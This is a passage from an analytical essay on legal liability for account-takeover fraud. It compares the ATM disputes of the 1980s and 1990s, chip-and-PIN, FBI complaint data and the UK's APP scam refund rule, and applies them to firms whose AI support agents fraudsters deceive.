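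The potter's stolen earnings have a definite amount, but her lost sales depend on what she would have sold during the lockout, and she has no invoice for the days she spent on recovery. She would also have to show that the thief got in through support, and only the platform has the log of that conversation. A lawyer would probably turn down a claim this small and uncertain unless hundreds of victims could sue together.

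European data law covers more kinds of harm, but the awards are small. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a victim can claim for distress as well as financial loss. In a 2023 case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as harm, and that the organisation must prove its security was adequate. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had copied from Facebook. It held that losing control of one's data is itself a harm and suggested that €100 might be a suitable sum.

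If each of the 20,225 people in Meta's count received €100, the total would be about €2 million. A payment of €100 would not repay someone who lost a business, but the total would far exceed the cost of comparing two email addresses. Britain has the same right to compensation, but its Supreme Court made small claims hard to combine in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), when it rejected a single claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users that offered no proof of what each had suffered.

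### What the Air Canada case settled

Firms cannot avoid these claims by blaming the software, and the case usually cited for this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

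Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, an online body for small claims. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The airline was liable even though another page of its website gave the correct rule.

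The potter's case is different because the agent misled nobody. A claim for negligent misrepresentation requires a false statement on which the claimant reasonably relied, and Moffatt bought a ticket because of what the chatbot wrote. In the support fraud, the fraudster lies to the agent, and the customer isn't part of the conversation. She has to show that the firm owed her a duty to keep a criminal out, and courts are less willing to find a duty to protect people from someone else's crime than a duty to speak accurately.

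Moffatt's loss was also easy to prove because it was the difference between two fares. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not put the relevant part in evidence, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a clause like Facebook's $100 limit would defeat the claim. The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, even in British Columbia.

The case would help the potter more directly if the agent had misled her too. Suppose she gets a notice that her email address has changed and asks the support chat about it, and the agent tells her the message is routine and she can ignore it. If she does, and the thief empties her account that night, she has relied on the firm's words much as Moffatt did.

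### The same fraud in three jurisdictions

The table assumes that the customer is a consumer who reports promptly and that the thief got in through the firm's support.

| Account | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, thief sends the money | Bank pays, and the customer owes $50 at most. For wires, the customer often pays, with the Citibank appeal pending | Bank refunds by the next business day | Bank refunds by the next business day and must prove gross negligence to recover the money |
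| Bank account, customer tricked into paying | Customer | Payment firms, for most domestic scams | Usually the customer |
| Brokerage account | Broker must restore securities moved without a valid order, but its terms may treat the thief's order as valid | Depends on the contract, with a free complaint to the ombudsman | Depends on the contract and national law |
| Crypto account | Usually the customer, though courts disagree on the EFTA | Usually the customer | Firm holding the coins, up to their market value, if the loss is attributable to it |
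| Phone number | Bank pays for bank thefts. For other losses, the customer must sue or arbitrate against the carrier | Bank pays for bank thefts. For other losses, the customer must claim against the carrier | Same as the United Kingdom |
| Social media or email account | Customer, beyond what the terms allow | Customer, with a possible small claim under data law | Customer, with a possible small claim under data law |
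| Shop account | Card issuer or shop for purchases on a saved card, customer for points and credit | Same as the United States | Same as the United States |

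## What ATM and card fraud show about liability

Cash machines (ATMs) took over work from bank clerks, much as AI support agents are taking over work from support staff. They also created a new kind of dispute, in which a customer denied making a withdrawal and no clerk had seen who made it. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American and British banks settled these disputes under opposite rules, so their experience offers an early test of how liability affects a firm that automates an identity check.

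### Who had to prove what

In traditional banking, a bank had to show that it had made each debit on the customer's instructions. Anderson's 1994 paper *Liability and Computer Security* describes how a New York court applied the same idea to cash machines. Dorothy Judd denied making withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and Citibank argued that she must have made them. The judge held that this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Federal rules also put the burden on the bank. In practice, Anderson writes, American banks refunded a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the claim was an attempted fraud.

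British banks maintained that no machine could debit an account without the customer's own card and PIN. They told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. A new code of practice later put the burden of proof on the banks, but the banks considered it met once they said that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at that place and time.

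Anderson cites an estimate that customers' false claims cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year. That is milder than the avalanche of false claims British bankers predicted if they refunded everyone who complained.

How much of the loss a firm pays depends on who has the burden of proof. Take the invented firm that automated its support without a verification step and had 1,200 account takeovers a year, at $8,000 each. The step would prevent $8 million of those losses a year and cost $1 million. Suppose the firm is liable whenever its support gave the thief access, but the victims must prove that, and only one in ten can. The firm then pays a tenth of the losses, so the step would save it only $800,000 a year, and it doesn't add the step. Now suppose the firm must pay unless it can prove a claim false, and that 100 people also file false claims each year, of which it can disprove only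 half. The other false claims cost it $400,000 a year. But the step now saves the firm the full $8 million, so it adds the step.

The burden of proof also affects which records a firm wants to keep. If victims must prove their case, the firm does better with poor records, because good ones mostly help victims win. If the firm must prove its case, the invented firm would pay up to $400,000 a year for records that exposed false claims. Some American banks similarly used cameras at their cash machines to resolve disputes in New York, Los Angeles and other places with more fraud.

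### Did British banks spend more?

The comparison became a founding example in the economics of security. Accounts of it usually include the surprising finding that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud", as Anderson and Moore put it in *Information Security Economics*. Other summaries leave out the spending. Anderson and Schneier (2005), in *Economics of Information Security*, say that poor regulation left British and Dutch banks without enough incentive to secure their machines, which a reader could easily take to mean that the banks didn't invest in security.

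British banks did invest in at least one kind of security equipment. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that handles PINs and secret keys so that a bank's own programmers never see them. Anderson reported in 1994 that British banks used these modules, while most American banks only encrypted PINs in software. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that at least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, and that, according to salesmen, only 300 of these processing centres had installed a module by late 1990.

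British banks spent more on modules, but whether they spent more overall is unproven. Neither paper compares the two countries' total security budgets, which would also include cameras, guards and audits.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. Anderson wrote in 2001 that American banks suffered "much less fraud", but he cited his own earlier article on cash machines, and the 1993 version has no American fraud rate. Moore later wrote that British losses were higher per head and cited the same 1993 paper, which doesn't contain that figure either.

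Even the British rate was uncertain. In June 1992 a government minister said errors affected no more than two in three million withdrawals. During the customers' lawsuit, the official figure rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, which would give about one customer in four a problem at some point in a lifetime of weekly withdrawals. The lower American fraud rate is therefore an expert's judgement, and no one seems to have measured it.

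Anderson was advising hundreds of customers who had sued British banks, so he was not neutral. But he was in a good position to judge, because he had interviewed former bank employees and criminals for the case and read the victims' statements.

### Why careless staff fit the moral-hazard reading

Anderson argued in 1994 that British banks bought expensive modules because the modules helped them win disputes, which would explain why they bought them even if customers were paying for the fraud. A bank could point to its modules when a customer complained. American banks had to refund the customer anyway, so they could gain only from the fraud the modules prevented, and they generally thought that wasn't worth the price.

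Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the extra fraud puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that the cause was moral hazard, meaning that British banks had become careless because the law shielded them from the losses. A module is easy to show to a court, but outsiders can't see whether staff lock up the keys or follow up a complaint.

The cases in Anderson's 1993 paper show how this could work. A bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank did not believe her, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. Staff elsewhere stole, expecting banks to ignore complaints. Another bank dropped the rule that two people had to control unissued cards and PINs, and its losses rose tenfold.

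British banks also learned little from complaints because they blamed the customer. Many disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, which the banks took as a sign of carelessness. But a thief on the local branch's staff would produce the same pattern. In one case described in the 1994 paper, a policeman found six withdrawals, totalling £460, that he did not remember making. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that customers were disputing another 150 to 200 transactions and that the bank had investigated none of them. The magistrates convicted him, but he later won his appeal.

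Moral hazard fits these cases well, but it isn't the only explanation. Anderson blames many of the failures on badly designed systems and a shortage of skilled people, problems that American banks had too. For example, a technician dismissed by a New York bank stole more than $80,000 by copying account numbers from discarded receipts. Anderson and Moore write only that moral hazard "may have been" the cause.

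Kim and Lee (2010), in *Optimal Online Banking Security Configuration Under Burden of Proof*, found a similar pattern in online banking and built a model to explain it. In their model, the bank decides which security programs customers must install. Copying a program costs the bank almost nothing, while customers put up with the waiting and extra passwords. In South Korea, customers who wanted a refund had to prove that they had not been grossly negligent. A bank there gains from each program that makes this harder to prove, so it requires more programs than customers want. Most Korean banking sites required at least four programs.

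In the United States the bank pays for fraud losses, and the model predicts that the bank will offer customers too little protection on their own computers. So making the bank fully liable doesn't guarantee good security either. Kim and Lee support both predictions with descriptions of what banks did, but have no fraud figures for comparison.

### Chip cards and PINs

Banks' terms for their online services also shifted risk to customers. According to *Electronic Commerce* (Bohm et al., 2000), the terms made customers liable for payments they had not authorised, although ordinary customers had no adequate way to protect themselves. The same argument then arose over chip card payments in shops.

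The card networks used liability to speed up the switch from magnetic strips to chips. Under rules that took effect in Europe in 2005 and in the United States in 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card falls on whichever side has not adopted the chip. If a thief uses a copy of a chip card in a shop without a chip reader, the shop's side pays. If the shop has a reader but the bank never put a chip on the card, the bank pays. This is a sensible way to get both sides to upgrade, since neither can save money by waiting for the other.

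According to Anderson's *Failures on fraud* (2008), the banks also hoped to blame the customer for a disputed payment if someone had used a PIN, and the merchant otherwise. A stolen PIN looks the same whoever types it, while a forged signature can look different from the real one, so a customer whose PIN had leaked was worse off in a dispute than under the signature system.

In 2007 Anderson and two colleagues examined the most popular PIN terminals in British shops and found that criminals could easily alter them to record card details and PINs. Visa had certified one of the models as secure. A bank that gave its shops cheap terminals saved millions immediately, and the resulting losses fell on cards from many other banks. Under British payment rules since 2009, a record of the PIN is not necessarily enough to show that the customer authorised a payment.

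British losses on cards that thieves had stolen or intercepted in the post fell from about £187 million in 2004 to £64 million in 2008, according to the payments industry's association, APACS. Over the same period, losses on purchases by internet, phone and post, where nobody checks a chip, rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Total card fraud rose from about £505 million to £610 million, then fell to about £440 million in 2009. Anderson described the fraud as diverted rather than stopped.

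Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened anyway, because online shopping was growing fast. Still, the chip protected in-person payments but not remote ones, and merchants rather than card issuers generally paid for remote fraud.

### Moore's comparison of American losses

In the 2025 paper *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore applies the same idea to cybercrime in general. He argues that banks and payment companies control a type of fraud well when they have to cover the losses, so criminals move to frauds where the victim pays.

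Moore begins with a scam he fell for. In April 2024 he paid a $789.99 request through PayPal after mistaking a text from his wife for confirmation that she had bought something. When he reported it the next evening, PayPal closed the case in 18 minutes because he had made the payment himself, and advised him to contact the seller, who was the scammer. Nobody told him to call his bank at once, though the payment took more than another day to clear. Moore thinks a quick call would probably have stopped it.

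To look at fraud more broadly, he uses complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. He separates four types of crime where intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), from eleven where they usually don't, such as investment scams and fake invoices sent to businesses. In 2023 the first group had more complaints than the second, 383,000 against 300,000, but far smaller losses. The last row comes from sorting the figures in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) the same way.

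| Year | Losses where intermediaries usually pay | Losses where they usually don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $915 million | $6.7 billion | 7 |
| 2022 | $895 million | $9.9 billion | 11 |
| 2023 | $628 million | $11.5 billion | 18 |
| 2025 | $1.19 billion | $15.9 billion | 13 |

The dollar gap has kept growing, but the ratio has fallen since 2023 because losses in the first group nearly doubled while those in the second rose 39%. Criminals may still be moving towards frauds that victims pay for, but the latest figures show this less clearly than Moore's did.

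The largest problem is that the figures depend on who reports, and someone whose bank has refunded a stolen card payment has little reason to write to the FBI. Losses in complaints about card and cheque fraud came to only $174 million in 2023, while the Nilson Report, a trade publication, puts American card fraud at more than $10 billion a year. Adding the Nilson figure would make Moore's two groups about the same size. Shame may also keep victims of romance scams from reporting, which would make the second group too small as well, by an unknown amount. Moore's figures are better read as measuring the losses that victims are left with, and those are concentrated where nobody else pays.

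Phishing is also hard to classify, because it is often the first step in another crime. The FBI gives each complaint a single type, so it may count a phishing message that leads to a fake investment as investment fraud. Reported phishing losses rose from $19 million in 2023 to $216 million in 2025 while complaints fell by about a third, which makes the category look unreliable. Account takeover, the crime closest to support fraud, has no category of its own, but the FBI separately counted about 4,700 complaints of it in 2025, with losses of $360 million.

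Moore chose the groups himself, and some of his choices affect the ratio. Almost half of the first group's losses in 2023 came from goods that never arrived or sellers who were never paid. A buyer who used a credit card can usually recover the money, but one who sent a bank transfer usually can't. Moving this category to the second group would raise the 2025 ratio from 13 to 24. Moore also left out personal data breaches, which accounted for $1.3 billion in 2025. Including them in the first group would lower the ratio to about 6. The second group is still larger in every version.

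Investment fraud is also a different kind of crime from card fraud. The average investment fraud complaint in 2025 involved about $118,000, against $15,000 for card and cheque fraud. A card has a spending limit, while a victim who believes in an investment may send savings for months and ignore the bank's warnings. Of the $8.6 billion in investment losses, $7.2 billion involved cryptocurrency. Moore accepts that some intermediaries can do little. A money-transfer company, for example, often can't know what a payment is for. If banks had to refund every investment scam, losses would probably fall, but they seem unlikely to fall to the level of card fraud.

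American liability rules hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, yet losses in the second group more than doubled. Liability may therefore explain which frauds grew, but not why they grew during those years. A better test would follow one kind of fraud before and after a change in who pays.

### What carries over to AI support

The reasoning in the Judd case applies almost unchanged to support fraud. The firm runs the system and holds the log, so it can easily find out what happened, which would be very hard for the potter.

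The firm can trace the source of a theft more easily than the banks could. When a thief used the right card and PIN, the bank's record was the same as if the customer had used them. A support log shows whether the agent changed the address shortly before the theft, so the firm can use it to tell thefts that began in support from those that began with malware on the potter's laptop.

A log entry showing that the caller passed verification proves only that someone gave the right answers, though firms may treat it as British banks treated their computer records. If passing verification were enough to meet the burden of proof, a firm with weak security questions would win nearly every dispute. The rule on PINs suggests a better approach, in which the firm has to show more than a successful check, such as evidence that the request came from a device the customer had used before.

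A firm that relies on its logs in court can expect the other side's experts to examine those logs. In one of Anderson's cases, the prosecution accused a woman of using a colleague's card, and the bank claimed that nobody could have made the withdrawal without it. Her defence demanded the bank's security manuals and audit reports, the bank refused, and the court acquitted her. A firm with an AI support agent might have to disclose the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and earlier complaints, and the vendor may be the only one with some of these records.

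The British banks' other mistake is also easy to repeat. If the AI support agent that gave a thief access to a customer's account also handles her complaint, it may reject the complaint because her contact details don't match the ones the thief entered, and the firm may never learn that its check failed. If the firm had to refund her unless it could disprove her claim, it would have to find out what happened.

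The ATM evidence on false claims may not apply well to AI customer support. The estimate of $15,000 a year per bank dates from about 1991, when customers disputed cash withdrawals that had daily limits and were sometimes photographed. A person can now make false claims against many firms from home, and for larger sums. An Instagram user could sell a valuable username privately and then report it stolen, and that claim would be harder to disprove than a false claim about a cash withdrawal.

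A refund would also do less for the potter than for the Hastings woman, who needed £8,600 back. Much of what the potter lost isn't money. A rule that covered only stolen money would give the firm too little reason to protect accounts that hold something else.

The bank also controlled more of the system. It issued the card, chose the PIN procedure and often ran the machine, whereas a support agent may rely on a code sent to a phone number that the carrier has just transferred to a thief. If the firm must still refund the customer, it will want to recover the money from the carrier. Card networks have long had rules for dividing losses between banks and merchants, but no comparable rules cover phone carriers, email providers and the firms that rely on codes sent through them.

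## What happened when British banks had to refund scam victims

Since 7 October 2024, when a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from a British account, the victim's bank must normally refund her and can recover half of the refund from the firm that held the fraudster's account. This kind of fraud is called an authorised push payment (APP) scam because the victim sends the money herself, and the rule is called the reimbursement requirement. It offers recent evidence of how firms respond when the law makes them pay for losses they could previously leave with customers.

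### The rule and whose costs it raised

The victim reports the scam to her own payment firm (the sending firm), which has two hours to alert the receiving firm and five business days to refund her. The sending firm can pause the five-day deadline to ask questions, but must decide by the 35th business day. It may deduct an excess of up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim.

The rule also sets a standard of caution for customers. A firm can refuse a refund if the customer, through gross negligence, ignored clear warnings, reported the scam late, failed to answer reasonable questions or refused to involve the police. A report made more than 13 months after the last payment is always too late. Firms can't apply this standard or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

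The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that pay by Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer network, or by CHAPS, which is used for large sums. It doesn't cover card payments, payments abroad, transfers between accounts at the same bank, or disputes about goods that arrived but didn't satisfy the buyer. It also excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and to other accounts that the victim controls.

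In *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, written for the consumer group Which?, Ramsey traces the rule to a formal complaint the group made to the payments regulator in 2016. A voluntary code followed in 2019, and most large banks signed it. In 2023 the firms that had signed refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses, and the others refunded 17%. Under the code the sending firm paid, and the receiving firm usually paid nothing, even though it had given the fraudster an account. The new rule therefore changed some firms' shares of a refund much more than others'.

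| Firm's position | Share of a refund before | Share of a refund now |
|---|---|---|
| Received the scam money | Usually nothing | Half |
| Sent the money, had not signed the code | Usually little, as it seldom refunded | Half |
| Sent the money, had signed the code | Usually all | Half |

Firms in the last row now pay a smaller share of each refund for scam payments their customers send, so the rule may even have weakened their incentive to stop outgoing scams. But they now pay more when their account holders receive scam payments.

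The regulator first planned a cap of £415,000 and cut it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry objected. It expected the lower cap to reduce refunds by £30 million a year. The difference in the first year was £4.9 million, although large investment scams from that year may still come to light.

### What the evaluation measured

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to study its own rule. The regulator used its legal powers to request monthly data from 23 payment firms, and the main fraud figures draw on 19 of them, which carry about 95% of Faster Payments. The consultants also received 15 replies to a voluntary survey and held 25 interviews, 11 of them with payment firms. They had no control group because the rule took effect across the whole market on the same day.

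Frontier Economics found that monthly scam losses were £6.1 million lower from October 2024 to September 2025 than from April to December 2023, after adjusting for the summer peak in scams. That is a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent over Faster Payments fell from £181 to £116. The comparison leaves out the nine months in between, when firms were preparing for the refund rule. Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid, since a claim made in 2025 may concern a scam from 2023. It counted only scams reported within six months, so that recent months would not look better just because victims had had less time to report.

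Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of losses. The share rose from 64% to 73% at firms that had signed the old code, and from 16% to 35% at the others.

The firms' total refund bill stayed about the same, because fewer scams saved them about £39 million a year and the higher refund rate cost them about as much. The earlier model of a firm that pays a share of its losses also predicts an unchanged bill. Its formula predicts that fraud falls by about 17% when refunds rise from 54% to 65% of losses, which is not far from the measured 21%. The match may be luck, since individual firms' refund bills changed by anything from a £14 million fall to an £18 million rise.

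Frontier Economics also puts the annual gain to customers at £73 million, made up of £34 million in unrefunded losses that no longer happen and £39 million in higher refunds. The £39 million is calculated as if fraud had stayed at its 2023 level, so it includes refunds on scams already counted as prevented in the £34 million. Without the double counting, customers gained about £65 million.

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, most of it on preventing fraud and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Both ranges are rough because the firms found it hard to separate the rule's costs from what they would have spent anyway.

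This calculation leaves out the trouble that extra checks caused honest customers. One firm told the consultants that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before", but firms supplied no comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they held up. Before the rule began, the regulator guessed that delays and extra friction would cost customers £6 million to £25 million a year. If that was right, the net result would be between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

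### Did the rule cause the fall?

The clearest evidence that the rule changed behaviour comes from a firm that had not signed the old code. According to Frontier Economics, the firm feared its scam losses could rise from a small sum to "15, 20 million" a year. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm built new detection models, added a way to hold suspicious payments while staff investigated, and monitored incoming money more closely. It described its potential losses as "the main driver behind the investment". Its actual losses were about half what it had forecast, though its forecast may have been too high.

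Most firms that had signed the code said they were already improving their controls on outgoing payments, but they gave the rule more credit for their work on incoming payments. One told the consultants that "the business case for monitoring inbound undoubtedly changed".

The fraud figures fit this account. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as the best. The five worst firms then cut their rate by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23%, and some not at all. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the rule worked, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most.

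Regression to the mean could produce part of that pattern. If 20 firms had equally good controls and fraudsters picked their targets at random each year, the five with the worst results in 2023 would probably look much better in 2025 without having changed anything. Frontier Economics used the same nine months of 2023 to rank the firms and as the baseline for measuring their improvement, so a temporary wave of attacks in those months would make a firm look both worse initially and more improved later. Ranking the firms on the first half of that period and measuring the change from the second half would reduce this problem.

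Luck is unlikely to explain all of the worst firms' improvement. Their cuts were very deep, and differences of 25 to 40 times among firms of any size are too large to come from chance alone. Regression to the mean also can't explain why total losses fell, because it moves firms closer to the average without lowering the average. But it does make the figures of 52% to 94% a poor guide to what liability would achieve at a typical firm.

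Other changes could have lowered the total. On 30 October 2024, three weeks after the rule began, a new law gave payment firms more time to hold suspicious payments. A service that checks whether the account name matches the intended recipient also expanded in October 2023 and October 2024, although the largest banks had used it since 2020. But fraudsters were gaining better tools, including AI, so scams might have increased without the rule. Frontier Economics calls its estimate conservative for this reason, which is plausible, but nobody can measure how much fraud there would have been.

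UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that consumers' claims for domestic scams over Faster Payments rose 20% in 2025, to £461 million. Frontier Economics explains that UK Finance counts claims when firms close them, so the 2025 total includes many old investment scams. This is a good explanation for part of the rise. But when Frontier compared the two sets of data by claim date and left out investment scams, losses in the second half of 2025 were still about 20% higher than in the second half of 2023.

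Fraud may have fallen when the rule began and then started to rise again. Victims made about 44,600 scam payments in June 2025, more than in any month of 2023 that the data cover. Many were small, and some fraudsters had begun asking for several small payments to avoid the banks' alarms. The 21% figure is an average over twelve months, so the later months may have been worse than the earlier ones. The estimated fall stays between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month under different assumptions about when firms started preparing, but this does not show whether the fall lasted.

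Investment scams are the largest gap in the evidence. They made up 29% of losses in April 2023, and victims often believe for months that their money is growing. Refundee, a company that helps victims make claims, told the consultants that its investment fraud clients took about 18 months on average to report. Its clients may have unusually difficult cases, but most investment scams from the rule's first year would still have been missing from the data firms supplied around December 2025.

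Frontier Economics assumes that scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, which would add £18 million to the yearly benefit. It reasons that these scams are larger, so firms have at least as much reason to prevent them. But firms can refuse claims made more than 13 months after the last payment. If many victims of investment fraud take 18 months to report it, firms will cover fewer of these losses and have less reason to prevent them than Frontier Economics assumes.

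### Where fraud may have moved

The rule doesn't cover payments abroad. Losses to scams that used them were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 while losses on domestic scams fell. Most of the people the consultants interviewed believed that fraudsters had moved at least some of their activity to payments outside the rule.

The timing suggests displacement but doesn't show how much. The figures for payments abroad count claims by the date firms reported them, so some of the 2025 losses came from earlier scams. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, even with the assumed £18 million from scams not yet reported, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still expects a net gain, because it thinks fraud would have grown without the rule.

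The rule's effect on scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges is harder to judge. Losses on these payments rose from about £59 million to £153 million between 2023 and 2025, but they were already climbing before the regulator settled the rule, and they fell slightly after it took effect. Many firms also include these losses in their general scam figures, so adding the whole increase to the rule's costs would count much of it twice. Scams between accounts at the same bank rose from under 2,000 cases to nearly 18,000, mostly for small sums.

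Total losses from fraud in which the thief makes the payment himself barely changed, from £709 million in 2023 to £703 million in 2025. Losses through online and telephone banking fell by about a third, while card losses rose. British banks already had to refund most of these losses, so liability has not eliminated this kind of fraud.

### Three different refund rates

Officials and journalists quote three refund rates for the same rule, and each has a different denominator.

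| Refund rate | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed APP scam losses, including many payments that the rule does not cover | Frontier Economics |
| 88% | Losses in claims that firms accepted as refundable | Payment Systems Regulator |
| 97% | Claims "in-scope of the policy", which the regulator does not define further | Payment Systems Regulator |

The 88% comes from a dashboard that the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) updated in July. It covers the 18 months to March 2026, during which firms refunded £316 million. The 97% comes from the regulator's statement on the evaluation. It may leave out money that the rule allows firms to keep back, but without a definition it can't be compared with the other two figures.

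The 65% is the best guide to how much of the loss firms bear. Victims made about 438,300 claims in those 18 months, and firms accepted about 301,500 of them, or 69%. Firms rejected others for reasons such as the claim being an ordinary dispute with a seller, and the 88% leaves out all of the rejected money. The excess and the cap explain some of the remaining gap. The average refund is only about £1,050, so a £100 excess reduces it noticeably.

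Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94% of confirmed losses. Part of this range reflects differences in how firms keep records and how many of their customers send money to crypto exchanges. But one consumer group described two cases with the same facts in which one bank paid within five days and the other refused. Each firm decides whether it owes a refund, which gives a reluctant firm some room to lower its share of the losses. The regulator has promised a consultation on more consistent decisions before the end of 2026.

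### Did customers become careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that refunds had made customers less careful. Ramsey notes that some banks had warned they would. Firms refused about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not met the standard of caution, and 0.5% because they had concluded that the customer had invented the scam, which is called first-party fraud. The regulator's dashboard shows that refusals for lack of caution fell to 2% of claims in the first quarter of 2026.

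These numbers are weak evidence of how cautious customers are. Nobody recorded refusals under this standard before October 2024, so the numbers can't show whether caution changed. They also depend on what a firm can prove and chooses to pursue. One firm refused 28% of its claims by value for lack of caution, while several refused none, and their customers are unlikely to differ that much. Three of the four grounds for refusal concern what the customer does after the scam, such as answering questions, so a very reckless payer who co-operates afterwards may still get a refund. One firm told the regulators that it had never refused a claim on these grounds because the threshold was so high.

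In January 2025, three months after the rule began, only 24% of 1,509 people surveyed knew of it. People can't become careless because of a refund they don't know about, so the first year is weak evidence of what would happen if most customers knew. The rule also changed refunds only modestly for most people, because the old code had already covered the largest banks.

The survey contains one sign of moral hazard. Among victims who had already received a refund, 53% were confident that they would get their money back if it happened again, compared with 30% of those who had not. This does not show that refunded victims became less careful, and the share of claims from repeat victims, which was already rising before the rule, did not rise faster afterwards.

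Payment firms were most worried about small purchases. One argued that a customer buying expensive trainers from a stranger online no longer has any reason to check the seller. The number of purchase scams rose by more than 10% after the rule began. Customers may have become less careful, or fraudsters may have moved to small payments that banks find hard to spot. The excess should limit carelessness on small purchases, because a customer who loses £80 gets nothing back from a firm that applies the full £100. But of the 11 firms that had signed the code or matched its refunds, only five apply an excess.

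Firms also suspect more false claims than they can prove. Among the 18 firms that supplied figures, suspected first-party fraud rose from an average of 1,500 cases a quarter, worth £2.4 million, before the rule to 2,600 cases, worth £2.8 million, after it. The whole increase came from a few medium and large firms that had not signed the code. The £2.8 million is about a twentieth of the average quarterly refunds on the regulator's dashboard, though the two figures cover different sets of firms. Some of the suspected claims must be genuine. Consumer groups point out that a firm with doubts can pause the refund deadline while it investigates.

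On balance, the refund rule does not seem to have made customers much more careless in its first year. Like the American cash-machine refunds, it did not lead to the widespread abuse that some bankers predicted.

### What published rankings changed

Britain also tried to influence banks through their reputations. In October 2023 the regulator began publishing figures for the 14 largest banking groups, showing how much scam money each sent, received and refunded. It expected customers to use the figures when choosing a bank, and banks to fear a poor ranking.

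Frontier Economics found little sign of either. Most interviewees discussed the rankings only when prompted, and payment firms mainly used them to compare themselves with rivals. Data on customers moving their current accounts gave no clear evidence that banks near the bottom lost more customers than other banks, or more than they had lost before. A few smaller firms did worry about bad press or attention from their supervisors.

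This counts against relying on reputation instead of liability, because customers could compare banks and switch between them. The regulator collected the figures on a common standard, Which? publicised them, and a free service moves current accounts from one bank to another. If customers seldom leave under these conditions, they are even less likely to leave a platform over failures in its AI support agent, for which nobody publishes figures.

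The test has limits. The figures came out long after the events they described, and customers may choose a bank for its app or branches and think about scams only after losing money. The rankings also appeared only a year before the reimbursement requirement, so firms may have given them little attention with a much stronger incentive coming. One person told the consultants that nobody wanted to be on the list but that "the primary driver was always going to be the regulation".

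### When the firm's own agent is deceived

The reimbursement requirement covers customers who were deceived, but in support fraud the fraudster deceives the firm's AI support agent. If he then takes money from a British bank account, the older rules on unauthorised payments apply. The British experience with reimbursement is more useful for accounts that those rules don't cover.

The receiving firm most resembles a deploying firm. It gave the fraudster an account after some identity check, it had no contract with the victim, and before October 2024 it usually paid nothing when the check failed. A platform whose agent puts a fraudster's email address on the potter's account has made a similar mistake at someone else's expense. When receiving firms became liable for half of each refund, they invested in monitoring, and the worst of them received much less scam money. This supports the model's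 prediction that a firm with a very small loss share will buy more protection when its share rises.

A deploying firm may even find the fraud easier to prevent. A bank often sees nothing unusual in an APP scam, because the real customer is using her own phone and insists on paying. Persuading her that she is being cheated can take several calls, some of them hours long. A deploying firm writes its own verification step and can delay or refuse an address change without persuading anyone. But a receiving firm can watch an account for weeks and freeze the money in it, while a support agent may have only one conversation to notice an impostor.

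The evidence on caution applies partly to AI customer support. Victims of APP scams send the money themselves, so their care matters more than the potter's. The figures on false claims are less useful, because a false APP claim has to cite a real payment into a British account, which the receiving firm can examine, whereas a false report of a stolen username leaves no such record.

The British figures also can't show how much a firm would spend to protect anything other than money, because the rule covers nothing else.

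If the potter and her followers lived in Britain, the rule would cover most of the money the followers sent for the false dinner sets. Their banks and the fraudster's bank would share the refunds, and the platform whose agent let the fraudster in would pay nothing toward them. Many of the consultants' interviewees complained about this kind of arrangement. About 69% of APP scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms, but only payment firms have to refund the victims. The followers' banks would see a small payment to a shop their customers know, and they could not fix the platform's verification step.

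## Making the firm liable for its AI support agent

The platform could fix that step, and lawmakers could give it a reason to by making it pay for thefts that begin in its customer support. Under the three basic liability rules, the firm that deploys the AI agent owes nothing, owes compensation only if it was careless (negligence), or owes compensation however careful it was (strict liability).

### Three rules for the same thefts

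The hypothetical firm's AI agent saves $5 million a year but lets thieves take over 1,200 accounts, losing $8,000 on each. A $1 million software lock would cut the number of stolen accounts to 200. If staff also reviewed suspicious changes every day, at a cost of $0.4 million, the number would fall to 100.

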